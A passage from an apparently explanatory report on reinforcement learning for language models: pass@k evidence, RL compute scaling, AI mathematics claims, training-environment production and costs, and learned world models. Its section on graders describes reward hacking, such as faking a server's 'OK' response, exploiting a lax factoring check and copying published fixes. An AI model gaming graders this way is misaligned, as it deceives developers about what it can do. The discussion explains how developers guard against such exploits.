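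Here π is the probability of an action, A is how far its reward is above the group's average, and the sum covers the other actions. The change is multiplied by π(v), so the probability of an action that the model almost never takes barely changes. At first, the fairly good action becomes more likely and the useless one less likely. Once the model chooses the fairly good action nearly every time, its reward is close to the average, so its probability rises little further. If the model then happens to try the better action, that action earns more than the average and gradually becomes the one the model usually chooses.

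The account predicts that training first narrows a model's range and later widens it. But in the example, the better action earns a higher reward, whereas a mathematics grader gives every right answer the same reward of 1, so a rare method can earn a higher average reward than a familiar one only if it succeeds more often.

The experiments give the theory partial support. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems. Ordinary GRPO left its pass@256 on AIME 2025 at 46.7%, the same as the base model's, while a version that used only attempts scoring below their group's average raised it to 66.7%. This version discourages failures without making the model favour the few successes it has sampled, which preserves variety. However, the difference is only six of AIME 2025's 30 problems. Wu and colleagues found that on AIME 2025 and Minerva, a model could solve more problems partway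 through training than at the start, but fewer by the end, which is the reverse of the order the theory predicts.

Waiting for a model to find a solution by chance can't work if it never finds one. Cai and colleagues, whose results appeared in June 2026, therefore had a stronger teacher model supply worked solutions to a few hard problems. They chose these problems by letting each weaker model try every training problem 256 times and picking a few that it solved rarely or never. They trained the weaker model on the worked solutions, continued with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times. Each round used only 20 to 43 worked solutions.

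The tests covered five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 contest-style problems. The new training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The five base models left a combined 538 problems unsolved. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

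This is good evidence that training that includes RL can widen a model's range, but not that RL alone can. The new methods may have come from the teacher, and the main comparison doesn't include a model that received the worked solutions but no RL afterwards. The single-try results are also less certain than the pass@256 results, because the paper gives one Qwen model's MATH500 score as 63.9% in the main results and 46.1% in an appendix.

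RL without a teacher can also widen the range of problems a model can solve on some tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the model's single-try score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, but its pass@1024 fell on most of the mathematics tests. Gains tended to appear where the base model rarely succeeded, which may explain why earlier studies of familiar mathematics benchmarks found so few gains.

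Cheng and colleagues then compared the methods the model used in 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after RL. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16. For one coding question, every base solution compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the search range. The base model may still produce such methods occasionally, since a method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

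The researchers explain both the gains and the losses by assuming that a model chooses from a fixed set of strategies and that RL changes how often it picks each one. When a rare strategy works on the training problems, RL makes it common, and the model can then solve harder problems that need it. RL also makes strategies that the training problems don't reward rarer, so the model stops solving problems that depend on them. This explanation doesn't require RL to create new strategies, but the researchers assume that the set is fixed and do not prove it.

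Even if RL only made familiar steps more reliable, it could help a model reach new results, because gains in accuracy compound over a long argument. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% increases the chance of completing 200 steps without an error from about one in 1.4 billion to 13%. The benchmark problems in these studies mostly have much shorter solutions, and the models have at most 32 billion parameters. The studies are therefore better evidence about what RL does to small models on contest problems than about whether it can help a large model find a long proof.

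### How gains grow with computing power

RL has so far accounted for a small share of the computing power used to train some well-known models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used about 100,000 hours of chip time on RL for R1-Zero, 3.75% of the computing power it used for pretraining. It also reports that OpenAI increased its RL computing power more than tenfold between o1 and o3. At R1-Zero's proportions, a 27-fold increase would make RL use as much computing power as pretraining.

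Khatri and colleagues measured what more RL buys by fitting a curve to a model's success rate, R, on problems it had not trained on:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the computing power used so far, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 0.31, its ceiling is 0.61, and B is 1. It reaches 0.46 at C_mid, 0.55 with four times as much computing power, and 0.58 with nine times as much.

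The researchers used more than 400,000 hours of chip time in all, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. The performance ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while many other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached it.

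Model size mattered too. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth as much RL computing power. The ceiling therefore depends on the model, the method and the set of problems, and a developer can raise it by changing any of them. The ceiling is also partly built into the formula, because no success rate can exceed 100%. Progress on any fixed test has to level off, even if the model is learning to solve harder problems that aren't on the test.

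Other curves may fit equally well over a limited range. Cheng and colleagues show that their model of strategy choice can produce either a curve that levels off or one that rises by a steady amount each time computing power is multiplied by the same factor. The fitted curves predicted later performance better for some training problems and test subjects than for others. Extrapolating either curve to a thousand times as much computing power would be risky.

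The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that the returns will be poor for a more basic reason. Like Patel, he starts from the point that a pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, which is at most a millionth of a bit per token for an attempt of a million tokens. Ord estimates that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available from an hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. The problem gets worse as developers turn to longer tasks.

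One reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Most of what a model learns from predicting a web page concerns wording and incidental facts, while a grade is direct evidence of whether the method worked. A model also needs much less information to choose among strategies it already has than to learn a new one from scratch. Ten bits are enough to pick one strategy out of a thousand. This fits the evidence that RL mostly changes how often models use existing strategies, but it also implies that RL would be a slow way to teach a model something entirely new to it.

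Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt. A grader can check each step of a proof or run many separate tests on a program. Developers can also save a model's successful solutions and train other models on every token of them. Ord's limit therefore applies most strongly to long tasks with a single verdict at the end, such as running a company for a year, and less strongly to RL in formal mathematics, where a program can check every line.

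### Results that nobody had recorded

AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton use as their main example, works in Lean, a language mathematicians use to write proofs that a program can check step by step. AlphaProof's language model proposes steps, a search explores where they lead, and Lean rejects any that don't follow. The system then learns from the proofs it finds, much as AlphaZero learned from its games. Guessing the right answer isn't enough, because Lean checks the whole proof.

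AlphaProof generated about a thousand more proofs for each human proof it started from. After people translated the problems into Lean, it solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, which brought their combined score to silver-medal level. AlphaProof outperformed most of the contestants on these problems, but the problems already had human solutions.

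FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard math problems, has the same limitation. Its hardest section, Tier 4, has research-level problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched the section in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had since corrected errors in many problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43. Few if any mathematicians could match the later score across so many specialities. But the people who wrote the problems already had the answers, so even a perfect score shows only that a model can outperform individuals.

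Open problems are a better test of whether a model can exceed what people know collectively, provided somebody checks that they are open. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. Bloom replied that he had listed them as open only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done something useful by finding solutions that mathematicians had already published, but it hadn't produced new ones.

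OpenAI made a much larger claim on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the collection includes a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It also includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of objects.

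Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the chance of a logical error is very small. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, because a model can prove a slightly different and much easier theorem. Someone also has to search the literature for earlier proofs.

The other manuscripts are much weaker evidence. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors. An unchecked proof can look convincing but fail at one step, and specialists often need months to find that step in a long argument. By 7 October the collection had been public for only a day, so the manuscripts cannot yet all be counted as discoveries.

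If even a few of the formally checked theorems turn out to be new, then AI trained partly on human records can exceed what people collectively know in mathematics. This would contradict Silver and Sutton's unqualified statement about human-centred training only if the human data were responsible for the discoveries. Under their theory, a system that tests its ideas against a reliable grader should make such discoveries.

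The mathematics results can't show how much RL contributed. GPT-6 Astra and AlphaProof both began with human text or human proofs, so they are closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero. Such systems can also search for a long time before they answer, and a checker can discard failed attempts without further training. Companies also choose which problems to attempt and which results to release.

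Separating these causes would require testing two copies of the same pretrained model, one with RL and one without, on the same open problems with the same checker and computing power. Yue, Wu and Cheng and their colleagues ran versions of this comparison, but they used small models and problems with known answers. Outsiders can't run it on a model that OpenAI hasn't released. If the copy without RL found the same theorems after more attempts, RL would have saved computing power but not extended what the model could discover. If it found none of them within any feasible number of attempts, RL would have made the discoveries possible in practice.

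## Producing training environments in quantity

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns nothing more from a problem once it solves it on every attempt, so developers need a steady supply of new problems, each with a reliable grader. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPADE* that because good human text is finite, the supply of environments increasingly limits the progress of AI agents. If they are right, that progress now depends less on how much people have written than on how fast developers can produce environments.

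### Inside a software environment

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and start-ups that build environments, for a study that Epoch had published by early 2026. They define a software environment as the actions a model can take, together with the files, programs and data that determine what each action does. A task adds an instruction and a grader. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

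Jiaxin Zhang's *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) uses the example of a web server that won't start. The starting state is a container, a sealed-off Linux system, in which the server has a fault, such as a configuration file that it lacks permission to read. The model's task is to get the site working, and it can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The grader is a short test program, hidden from the model, that requests a page and gives a reward of 1 if the server responds and 0 if it doesn't.

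On one attempt, the model might try to start the server, read an error message about permissions, correct the permissions and start the server again. After each command, a program called the scaffold adds the output to the text the model reads before choosing its next command. When the model finishes, the test successfully requests the page and the attempt receives a reward of 1. On another attempt, the model might delete the configuration file by mistake and receive 0. Developers run many attempts from identical copies of the container and use the rewards to update the model, for example with GRPO.

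An engineer can create this task by setting up a healthy server, confirming that the test passes, and then adding the fault. The SWE-smith system applies a similar method to real software. It alters a program until one of the program's own tests fails, which can produce hundreds of repair tasks from a single project.

### What environments cost

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that a copied website often costs about $20,000, that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, and that more than 35 companies have formed to sell environments. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack.

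Mathematics problems are much cheaper because they need no simulated software. DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 hours of chip time to build, or a little over one dollar and one hour per problem. But one founder told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics improves other abilities less than training on other kinds of task does.

At $200 to $2,000 each, 100,000 software tasks would cost $20 million to $200 million to write. The computation to train on them could cost more. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50. At that price, 64 attempts at a task would cost $480, and using the task five times over its life would bring the total to $2,400, or $240 million for 100,000 tasks.

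Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading developers that buying cheap tasks is a false economy. The result also depends heavily on the cost of an attempt. At $1 per attempt instead of $7.50, the same calculation gives $320 per task and $32 million in total.

The largest developers can afford either figure. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite. A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks even at $2,000 each. That sum is about 5% of the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026.

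Quality is harder to buy. Interviewees said they could find experts to write tasks, but that managing them and checking their work was the main constraint on growth. Contractors may use a language model instead of their own expertise. One researcher complained of many "useless bad environments", mostly buggy copies of websites made quickly with AI.

A task must also suit the model's current ability. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of producing at least one success to learn from in 64 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so developers want proof that a person has solved it without help. Once the model succeeds around 70% of the time, developers may replace the task with a harder one.

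A collection of tasks therefore loses value as the model improves. As long as people have to write the replacements, environments fail Javed's test, because production would stop if those people went on holiday. Researchers have tried to automate the work by writing programs that generate problems, having language models write entire environments, and having a model set problems for itself.

### Programs that generate problems

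For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments, each with a program that generates problems and another that grades the answers. Every environment has adjustable difficulty. In the sorting environment, for example, the lists start at about three numbers and get about 10% longer at each level, reaching roughly 20 numbers by level 20.

Training starts at the easiest level. Once the model gets 90% of its attempts right at the hardest level so far, the program adds the next level. It draws problems from the four hardest levels available, so the model spends little time on ones it has mastered. When Zeng and colleagues fixed the difficulty at a low level, the model mastered everything and stopped learning. A wide fixed range kept it learning, but many of the problems were too easy or too hard to be useful.

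They then used all 400 environments to train ProRL-1.5B-v2, the small model that lost more problems than it gained in Wu and colleagues' study. Its progress had stalled after more than 20,000 hours of chip time training on about 136,000 problems. Training it in the new environments for 1,100 hours raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised the score by only 0.49 points.

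This method can generate unlimited problems, but people still have to write each kind of problem. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write the environments and found it hard to maintain quality. The main difficulties were writing clear instructions, generating valid and varied problems, and making graders that could handle unexpected answers.

### Models that write entire environments

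Other teams have automated more of this work for tool use, in which a model completes a request by calling other programs. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentScaler, a system from Alibaba. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, AgentScaler starts with more than 30,000 APIs, which are interfaces that let one program use another, and sorts them into over 1,000 domains.

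For each domain, AgentScaler creates a database and writes code for tools that read or change it. It links two tools when one can use the other's output, then follows random paths through these links to create tasks. In a retail domain, a path might look up a customer, find an order and issue a refund. The grader compares the final database with the one a correct solution would produce, and checks which tools the model used.

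AgentScaler's 30-billion-parameter model scored 61.8 on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and 60.0 on ACEBench-Agent, another test of tool use, according to results collected by Liu and colleagues. In their own tests, a Qwen model of the same size scored 49.0 and 62.0 without training on synthetic environments. The test procedures differed, and the starting models may have too, so these figures can't isolate the effect of AgentScaler's environments.

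The usual way to generate an environment automatically is to have a language model write the code, then run the code and give the model any error messages so it can try again. One such system, Agent World Model, got more than 85% of its environments to run on the first try. But a program that runs can still contain an impossible task. Another system, Endless Terminals, therefore gives a strong model 16 attempts at each task and keeps only the tasks the model solves at least once, which discards about half.

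This filter works against the aim of exceeding existing models. If the strongest available model never solves a task, the developer can't tell whether the task is broken or too hard, and the filter discards it either way. AgentScaler is further limited because it trains its model to imitate successful attempts instead of using RL. A model that learns only by imitation gets no examples for tasks its teacher can't solve.

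### Models that set problems for themselves

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes problems and solves them, and Python checks the answers. The model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The researchers then hide one of these three parts, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

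The model can set a problem that is harder to solve than it was to write. For example, it might write a program that multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and propose 1,009 and 2,003 as the input. Python returns 2,021,027. Predicting this output takes one multiplication, but finding an input that produces it requires factoring the number, as in Yudkowsky's example.

The model also earns a reward for each problem it writes. If r is the share of attempts that solve the problem, the reward is 1 − r, except that it is zero if the model always or never solves the problem. The reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one solved half the time. This pushes the model to write problems it can only just solve.

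The training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6. The mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training problem was about code. Larger models gained more, with average improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

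The "zero" in the name refers only to the problems used in RL. Each of these models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. The starting model also mattered, as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained only 3.2 points.

Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to entire environments. In their system, SPADE, a model writes a game in Python, including its rules and grader, along with a hint about how to win. It then plays the game both with and without the hint. Part of its reward for designing the game is the difference between its average scores:

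reward for the design = average score with the hint − average score without it

In one game about audio settings, the average score was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. This part of the reward is zero for games that the model always wins and for games that it can't win even with the hint. The rest of the reward favours games that the model wins 40% to 60% of the time.

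The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and compared it with models trained for the same number of rounds on fixed environments. They tested all the models on mathematics, science, coding and puzzles.

| Training environments | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 50.2 |
| Games the same model wrote in advance | 51.4 |
| Zeng and colleagues' 400 environments | 53.0 |
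| Games that SPADE wrote during training | 58.3 |

Most of the improvement was on puzzles, while the score on AIME 2025 rose only from 61.5 to 62.8.

SPADE's environments also depend on human writing. Before the model designs a game, it receives a passage from a collection of about 15,000 documents on mathematics and science. Liu and colleagues scored the variety of the games, with 1 meaning that they are all completely different. The score was 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them, so the model soon repeated itself when it had no passage to work from. When the model had the documents but was not trained to design games, the score was 0.70. The variety therefore came from the documents, while training the model to design games mainly helped to set the difficulty.

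### More environments for the same computation

Models trained on more environments usually get more training too, so the clearest evidence comes from experiments that vary the number of environments and hold the amount of training constant. Zeng and colleagues trained four models with the same setup, one each on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of their environments, and tested them on 50 environments that none had trained on. Results improved with each increase in the number of environments. Because a single environment can generate unlimited problems, the models trained on fewer environments had enough data but too little variety.

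Three papers from 2026 found similar benefits elsewhere:

- In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), spreading 20,000 coding problems over four kinds of task instead of one improved results on mathematics tests.
- *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains models to operate computers, compared 10 environments with 80 while keeping the number of example attempts at 3,000. Variety helped, and so did doubling the number of attempts.
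- *POSEIDON* (2026), which builds scientific tasks from software projects, found that drawing a fixed number of attempts from more projects improved training. Making the environments harder did not, within the range it tested.

Adding training environments helps less reliably when models have to work from images. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 visual environments and increased the number used in training while keeping computation fixed. Performance fluctuated as the number grew, and a carefully chosen set of 30 beat the full 200.

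One cause is that training on one task can make a model worse at another. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of environments and compared it with models specialised in one environment each. The mixture lowered the average score from 48.4 to 43.2. When they replaced the images with text descriptions of the same situations, the mixture lowered the score only from 70.4 to 69.5.

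Several teams also report that each additional environment helps less than the last, but the evidence isn't always clear. *EnvFactory* (2026) found a larger gain when going from 50 to 75 tool-use environments than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain would be expected from the second even without diminishing returns. The larger sets probably also involved more training.

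### How models exploit graders

In the factoring example, if the programmer forgets to require numbers greater than 1, the model can answer "1 and 2,021,027" and earn the full reward without factoring anything. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the grader without doing the intended task. In the web-server example, the model could replace the broken server with a tiny program that answers every request with "OK".

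Barber and Denain report that models have cheated on coding tasks by searching for a published solution or by looking at later versions of the software that already contain the fix. Their interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it took "many many iterations".

RL makes the problem worse because it reinforces whatever earns the reward. Suppose a trick works in 3% of a model's attempts. On an easy task that the model also solves properly in 60% of attempts, the trick accounts for about 5% of the successes. On a hard task that it solves properly in only 1%, the trick accounts for 75%, and training mostly teaches the trick. Developers need harder tasks as their models improve, so they increasingly train in conditions that favour cheating.

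A more capable model can also find flaws in the grader that its author didn't think of. If the author can't understand the model's work, reading the attempt may not reveal the problem. Using another language model as the grader doesn't necessarily help. The R2E-Gym paper, which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that a model grading attempts without running the code responded more to the style of the reasoning than to whether the repair was correct.

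Developers can guard against reward hacking by using exact checks, such as Lean's for mathematical proofs, or by having another model look for loopholes before training begins. An exact check doesn't help, though, if it tests for the wrong conditions. Barber and Denain also say that models have become less prone to reward hacking over the past year.

When one model writes both the environment and the grader, it can reward its own mistakes. SPADE's hint rule removes the incentive to write games that are easy to win, but it can't detect every bad grader. If a game has a loophole that the model finds only with the hint, the gap between its scores with and without the hint will be large, and the design will earn a high reward.

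### Whether a model can write an environment that teaches it something new

A model can write an environment that trains it beyond its current abilities if checking an answer is easier than finding one. Writing a grader can take much less ability than passing its test. For example, the people who wrote the rules of Go could not have beaten AlphaGo Zero, but those rules were enough to train it.

Several of Zeng and colleagues' environments exploit this gap by starting from the answer. To create a calculus problem, the program generates a random function and calculates its derivative, which is routine. The model must then find a function with that derivative, which can be much harder. The grader can check the model's answer without solving the problem, by differentiating the answer and comparing the result with the original derivative.

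A problem can be far harder to solve than to check. One environment gives the model a map of points joined by one-way roads and asks for a route that visits every point exactly once. The program chooses a random order for the points, adds the roads that make this route possible, and then adds more roads to hide it. With 30 points, there are about 2.7 × 10^32 possible orders. Some methods avoid trying most of them, but nobody knows one that is fast for every large map. To check a proposed route, the grader only has to confirm that it includes every point once and that the 29 roads between consecutive points exist.

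This evidence counts against the source limit, because people can build an environment without being able to solve its tasks. It also eases the supply limit for problems of this kind, since a computer can generate an endless number of them. But the answers themselves are usually worthless, because nobody needs a route through a random map, so the benefit has to come from methods the model can use elsewhere.

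Language models have also had trouble designing such environments. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues found that even the best models often struggled to design tasks that are easier to check than to solve, which usually took expert knowledge. SPADE shows that a model can now improve by training in environments it writes. But its tests measure only how often the model succeeds, so they can't show whether RL gave it new abilities.

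For many useful tasks, checking a solution is about as hard as finding one. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* observes that it is easy to ask a model to explain why a computer system failed, but hard to write a program that can tell a correct explanation from one that is plausible but wrong. Judging a business strategy or a research plan may require as much expertise as producing it, and the result may depend on events that haven't happened yet.

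A model also can't create evidence about the world by writing a program. In a simulated trial of a new drug, for example, the patients' responses would reflect the model's existing assumptions.

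## Simulated physical worlds, programmed and learned

A simulated drug trial would be more useful if its rules came from measurements of patients instead of a language model's assumptions. Simulators of the physical world can get their rules from outside a language model in two ways. Programmers can write known physics into the simulator, or they can train a world model on recordings to learn how things behave. Either way, an agent can practise tasks that would be slow, expensive or dangerous in reality.

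### Worlds written as physics

A programmed simulator keeps a list of objects with their positions, velocities and masses, and updates it in short steps. For each object, it adds up the forces, F, and calculates a new velocity, v′, and a new position, x′:

v′ = v + (F/m) · Δt

x′ = x + v′ · Δt

Here m is the object's mass and Δt is the length of the step, often a few thousandths of a second. Further rules cover collisions, friction and joints. The agent receives some of these numbers, or an image that the program draws from them, and sends back motor commands. Video games work similarly, but their designers choose rules to make the game fun rather than realistic.

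In sim-to-real training, researchers train an agent in a simulator and then run it on a real machine. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) explains that they start in a simulator because RL is so fragile that training an agent on a new problem can take many tries, even when the simulator is fast. Repeating all of them on a real machine would be far harder. But the method works only where people can build an accurate simulator, which isn't always possible for complex physical systems.

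A simulator can have the right equations but the wrong numbers. Suppose a robot has to push a one-kilogram box across a table. The box starts to slide when the push exceeds μ × 9.8 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If the simulator sets μ at 0.3, a push of 4 newtons moves the box, and the robot learns to push that hard. On a real table where μ is 0.5, moving the box takes more than 4.9 newtons, so the same push fails.

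Developers can reduce this problem by randomising the physics. For each practice run, the simulator might choose a μ between 0.2 and 0.6 and vary the weight of the box and the delay in the motors. A gentle push then fails on some tables, while a hard one sends the box over the edge of others, so the agent does best by watching the box and pushing harder until it moves. It can then handle a table whose friction nobody has measured, as long as the real value falls within the range. Randomisation can't prepare it for anything the simulator leaves out, such as a loose lid that slides off when the robot pushes the box.

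Somebody has to write a rule for every such effect. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on an agent for 3D worlds, observes that the complexity of these simulators depends on how much physical realism and how many kinds of object people can build into them.

### Worlds learned from video

A world model learns its rules from recordings. At each moment it estimates

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

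A learned world model estimates the probability of the next observation, usually a video frame, given all the past observations and the agent's actions. Training resembles the pretraining of a language model, with frames in place of tokens, except that the prediction also depends on what the agent does. To use the model as a simulator, a computer generates a frame from these probabilities, shows it to the agent, adds the agent's action to the history and generates the next frame.

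DeepMind's Genie 3, released in August 2025, creates a world from a text description. It produces 24 frames a second at 720p, fast enough for someone to explore the world as it appears, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. The Decoder notes that nobody has to program the physical rules or supply a 3D model first. Developers can therefore create a new forest or shopping street by typing a sentence, while a games studio would take months to build one. Google DeepMind (2025) claims that this makes it possible to train agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments.

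The accuracy of a learned simulator depends on what its recordings cover, how much the model has learned from them, and how far back its memory extends. Its errors can also be hard to see. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* argues that a model can show a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without knowing any physics. An agent could still learn from such a model if the ball ended up in the right place, but a realistic picture doesn't establish that the ball's position is right, especially after an unusual action.

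Most video comes without a record of the actions behind it, which can make it hard for a model to learn what actions do. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested how much of this information a model needs. They trained a model on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, a game set in randomly generated worlds, but included the players' key presses and mouse movements for only some of the recordings. Having the actions for 100 hours gave the model 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. So a world model can learn most of what it knows from video alone, and needs relatively few hours of recorded actions to learn what the keys and mouse do.

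### Practising inside a model of Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues used this kind of model to train an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in Minecraft. A player has to make a wooden pickaxe, use it to get stone for a better one, then find and smelt iron for a third before digging for diamonds. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 never played the game during training. An earlier agent, Dreamer 3, learned to find diamonds without human data by playing the actual game for 100 million steps, as *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports.

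Its training had three stages. The world model first learned to predict the recorded video. The researchers then extended it to imitate the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict when a task would earn a reward. Finally, the agent practised inside the model in short runs, each starting from a moment in one of the recordings. At each step, the agent chose an action, and the model generated the next frame and predicted the reward. The training procedure reinforced actions that led to more reward than the agent had predicted.

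Each frame of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.997. At Minecraft's 20 frames a second, a reward one second away kept 94% of its value, but one a minute away kept only about 3%. The agent was therefore learning a set of short tasks rather than a plan for finding diamonds. When the researchers tested it, they supplied the plan as a fixed list of instructions, the first of which was to get ten logs.

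An agent that practises in a learned model can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and several parts of the design guard against this. The part of the model that predicts the next frame has no access to the task. If it did, it might learn that players who look for diamonds tend to find them, and show the agent a diamond regardless of the agent's actions. For a similar reason, the researchers trained these predictions on ordinary play. Training on only successful runs would have made the model predict success too often. They also penalised the agent for straying far from how people play. This probably helps keep the agent in situations the model can predict, but it also makes it harder to discover strategies that no player has used.

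The researchers then ran the agents in the real game, for 1,000 hour-long episodes in new worlds. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent reached a milestone.

| Milestone | Imitation alone | Imitation starting from the world model | After practice inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 16.2 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
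| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Both agents had learned from the same recordings, so the difference between the last two columns shows what practice added. Practice helped most with the harder milestones. It also cut the average time to reach the iron pickaxe in successful runs from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. Seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes is few, but if practice had made no difference, the chance that the agent that had practised would find all seven would be only 1 in 128.

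For most milestones, learning to predict the video helped more than practising did. Some of that benefit may have come from extra data, because the imitation-only agent learned from only the task-relevant parts of the recordings. Dreamer 4 remains far worse than an experienced player. The experiment therefore shows that practice in a learned simulator can improve on imitation, but not that it can make an agent better than the people it imitates.

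Dreamer 4's model was accurate enough for this, though Hafner and colleagues call it "far from a full clone of the game". A person who tried 16 Minecraft tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. That earlier model would generate large structures by itself once the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model retains only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

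They also trained a version of the simulator on 180 hours of robot recordings. People could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects or flip over a bowl, and the results looked physically right. The researchers did not train a robot in the simulator, so this work doesn't show whether practice there would help a real one.

### SIMA 2 and worlds that nobody built

SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, can operate in many virtual worlds. It is a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model that sees a game's screen and responds with key presses and mouse movements, as a person would. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing, and then through reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Its training covered three research simulators and seven commercial games, including one about mining asteroids and another played as a goat.

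In those worlds, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced players with the same time limits. On the automatically graded tasks, the ordinary Gemini Flash-Lite model succeeded in only 3.2% of attempts and the larger Gemini Pro in only 7.0%, even after the researchers had worked on the prompts. Training in simulated worlds therefore mostly filled a large gap left by pretraining on text and images, which supports the idea that richer environments can broaden a model's abilities.

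After the training that broadened its skills, SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the original Flash-Lite on AIME, the mathematics contest, and 20% lower on a set of hard science questions. The SIMA Team describes these losses as modest, but they are large enough to matter for a claim about general intelligence. They occurred even though the researchers had mixed ordinary text and images into the training data to preserve the model's existing skills.

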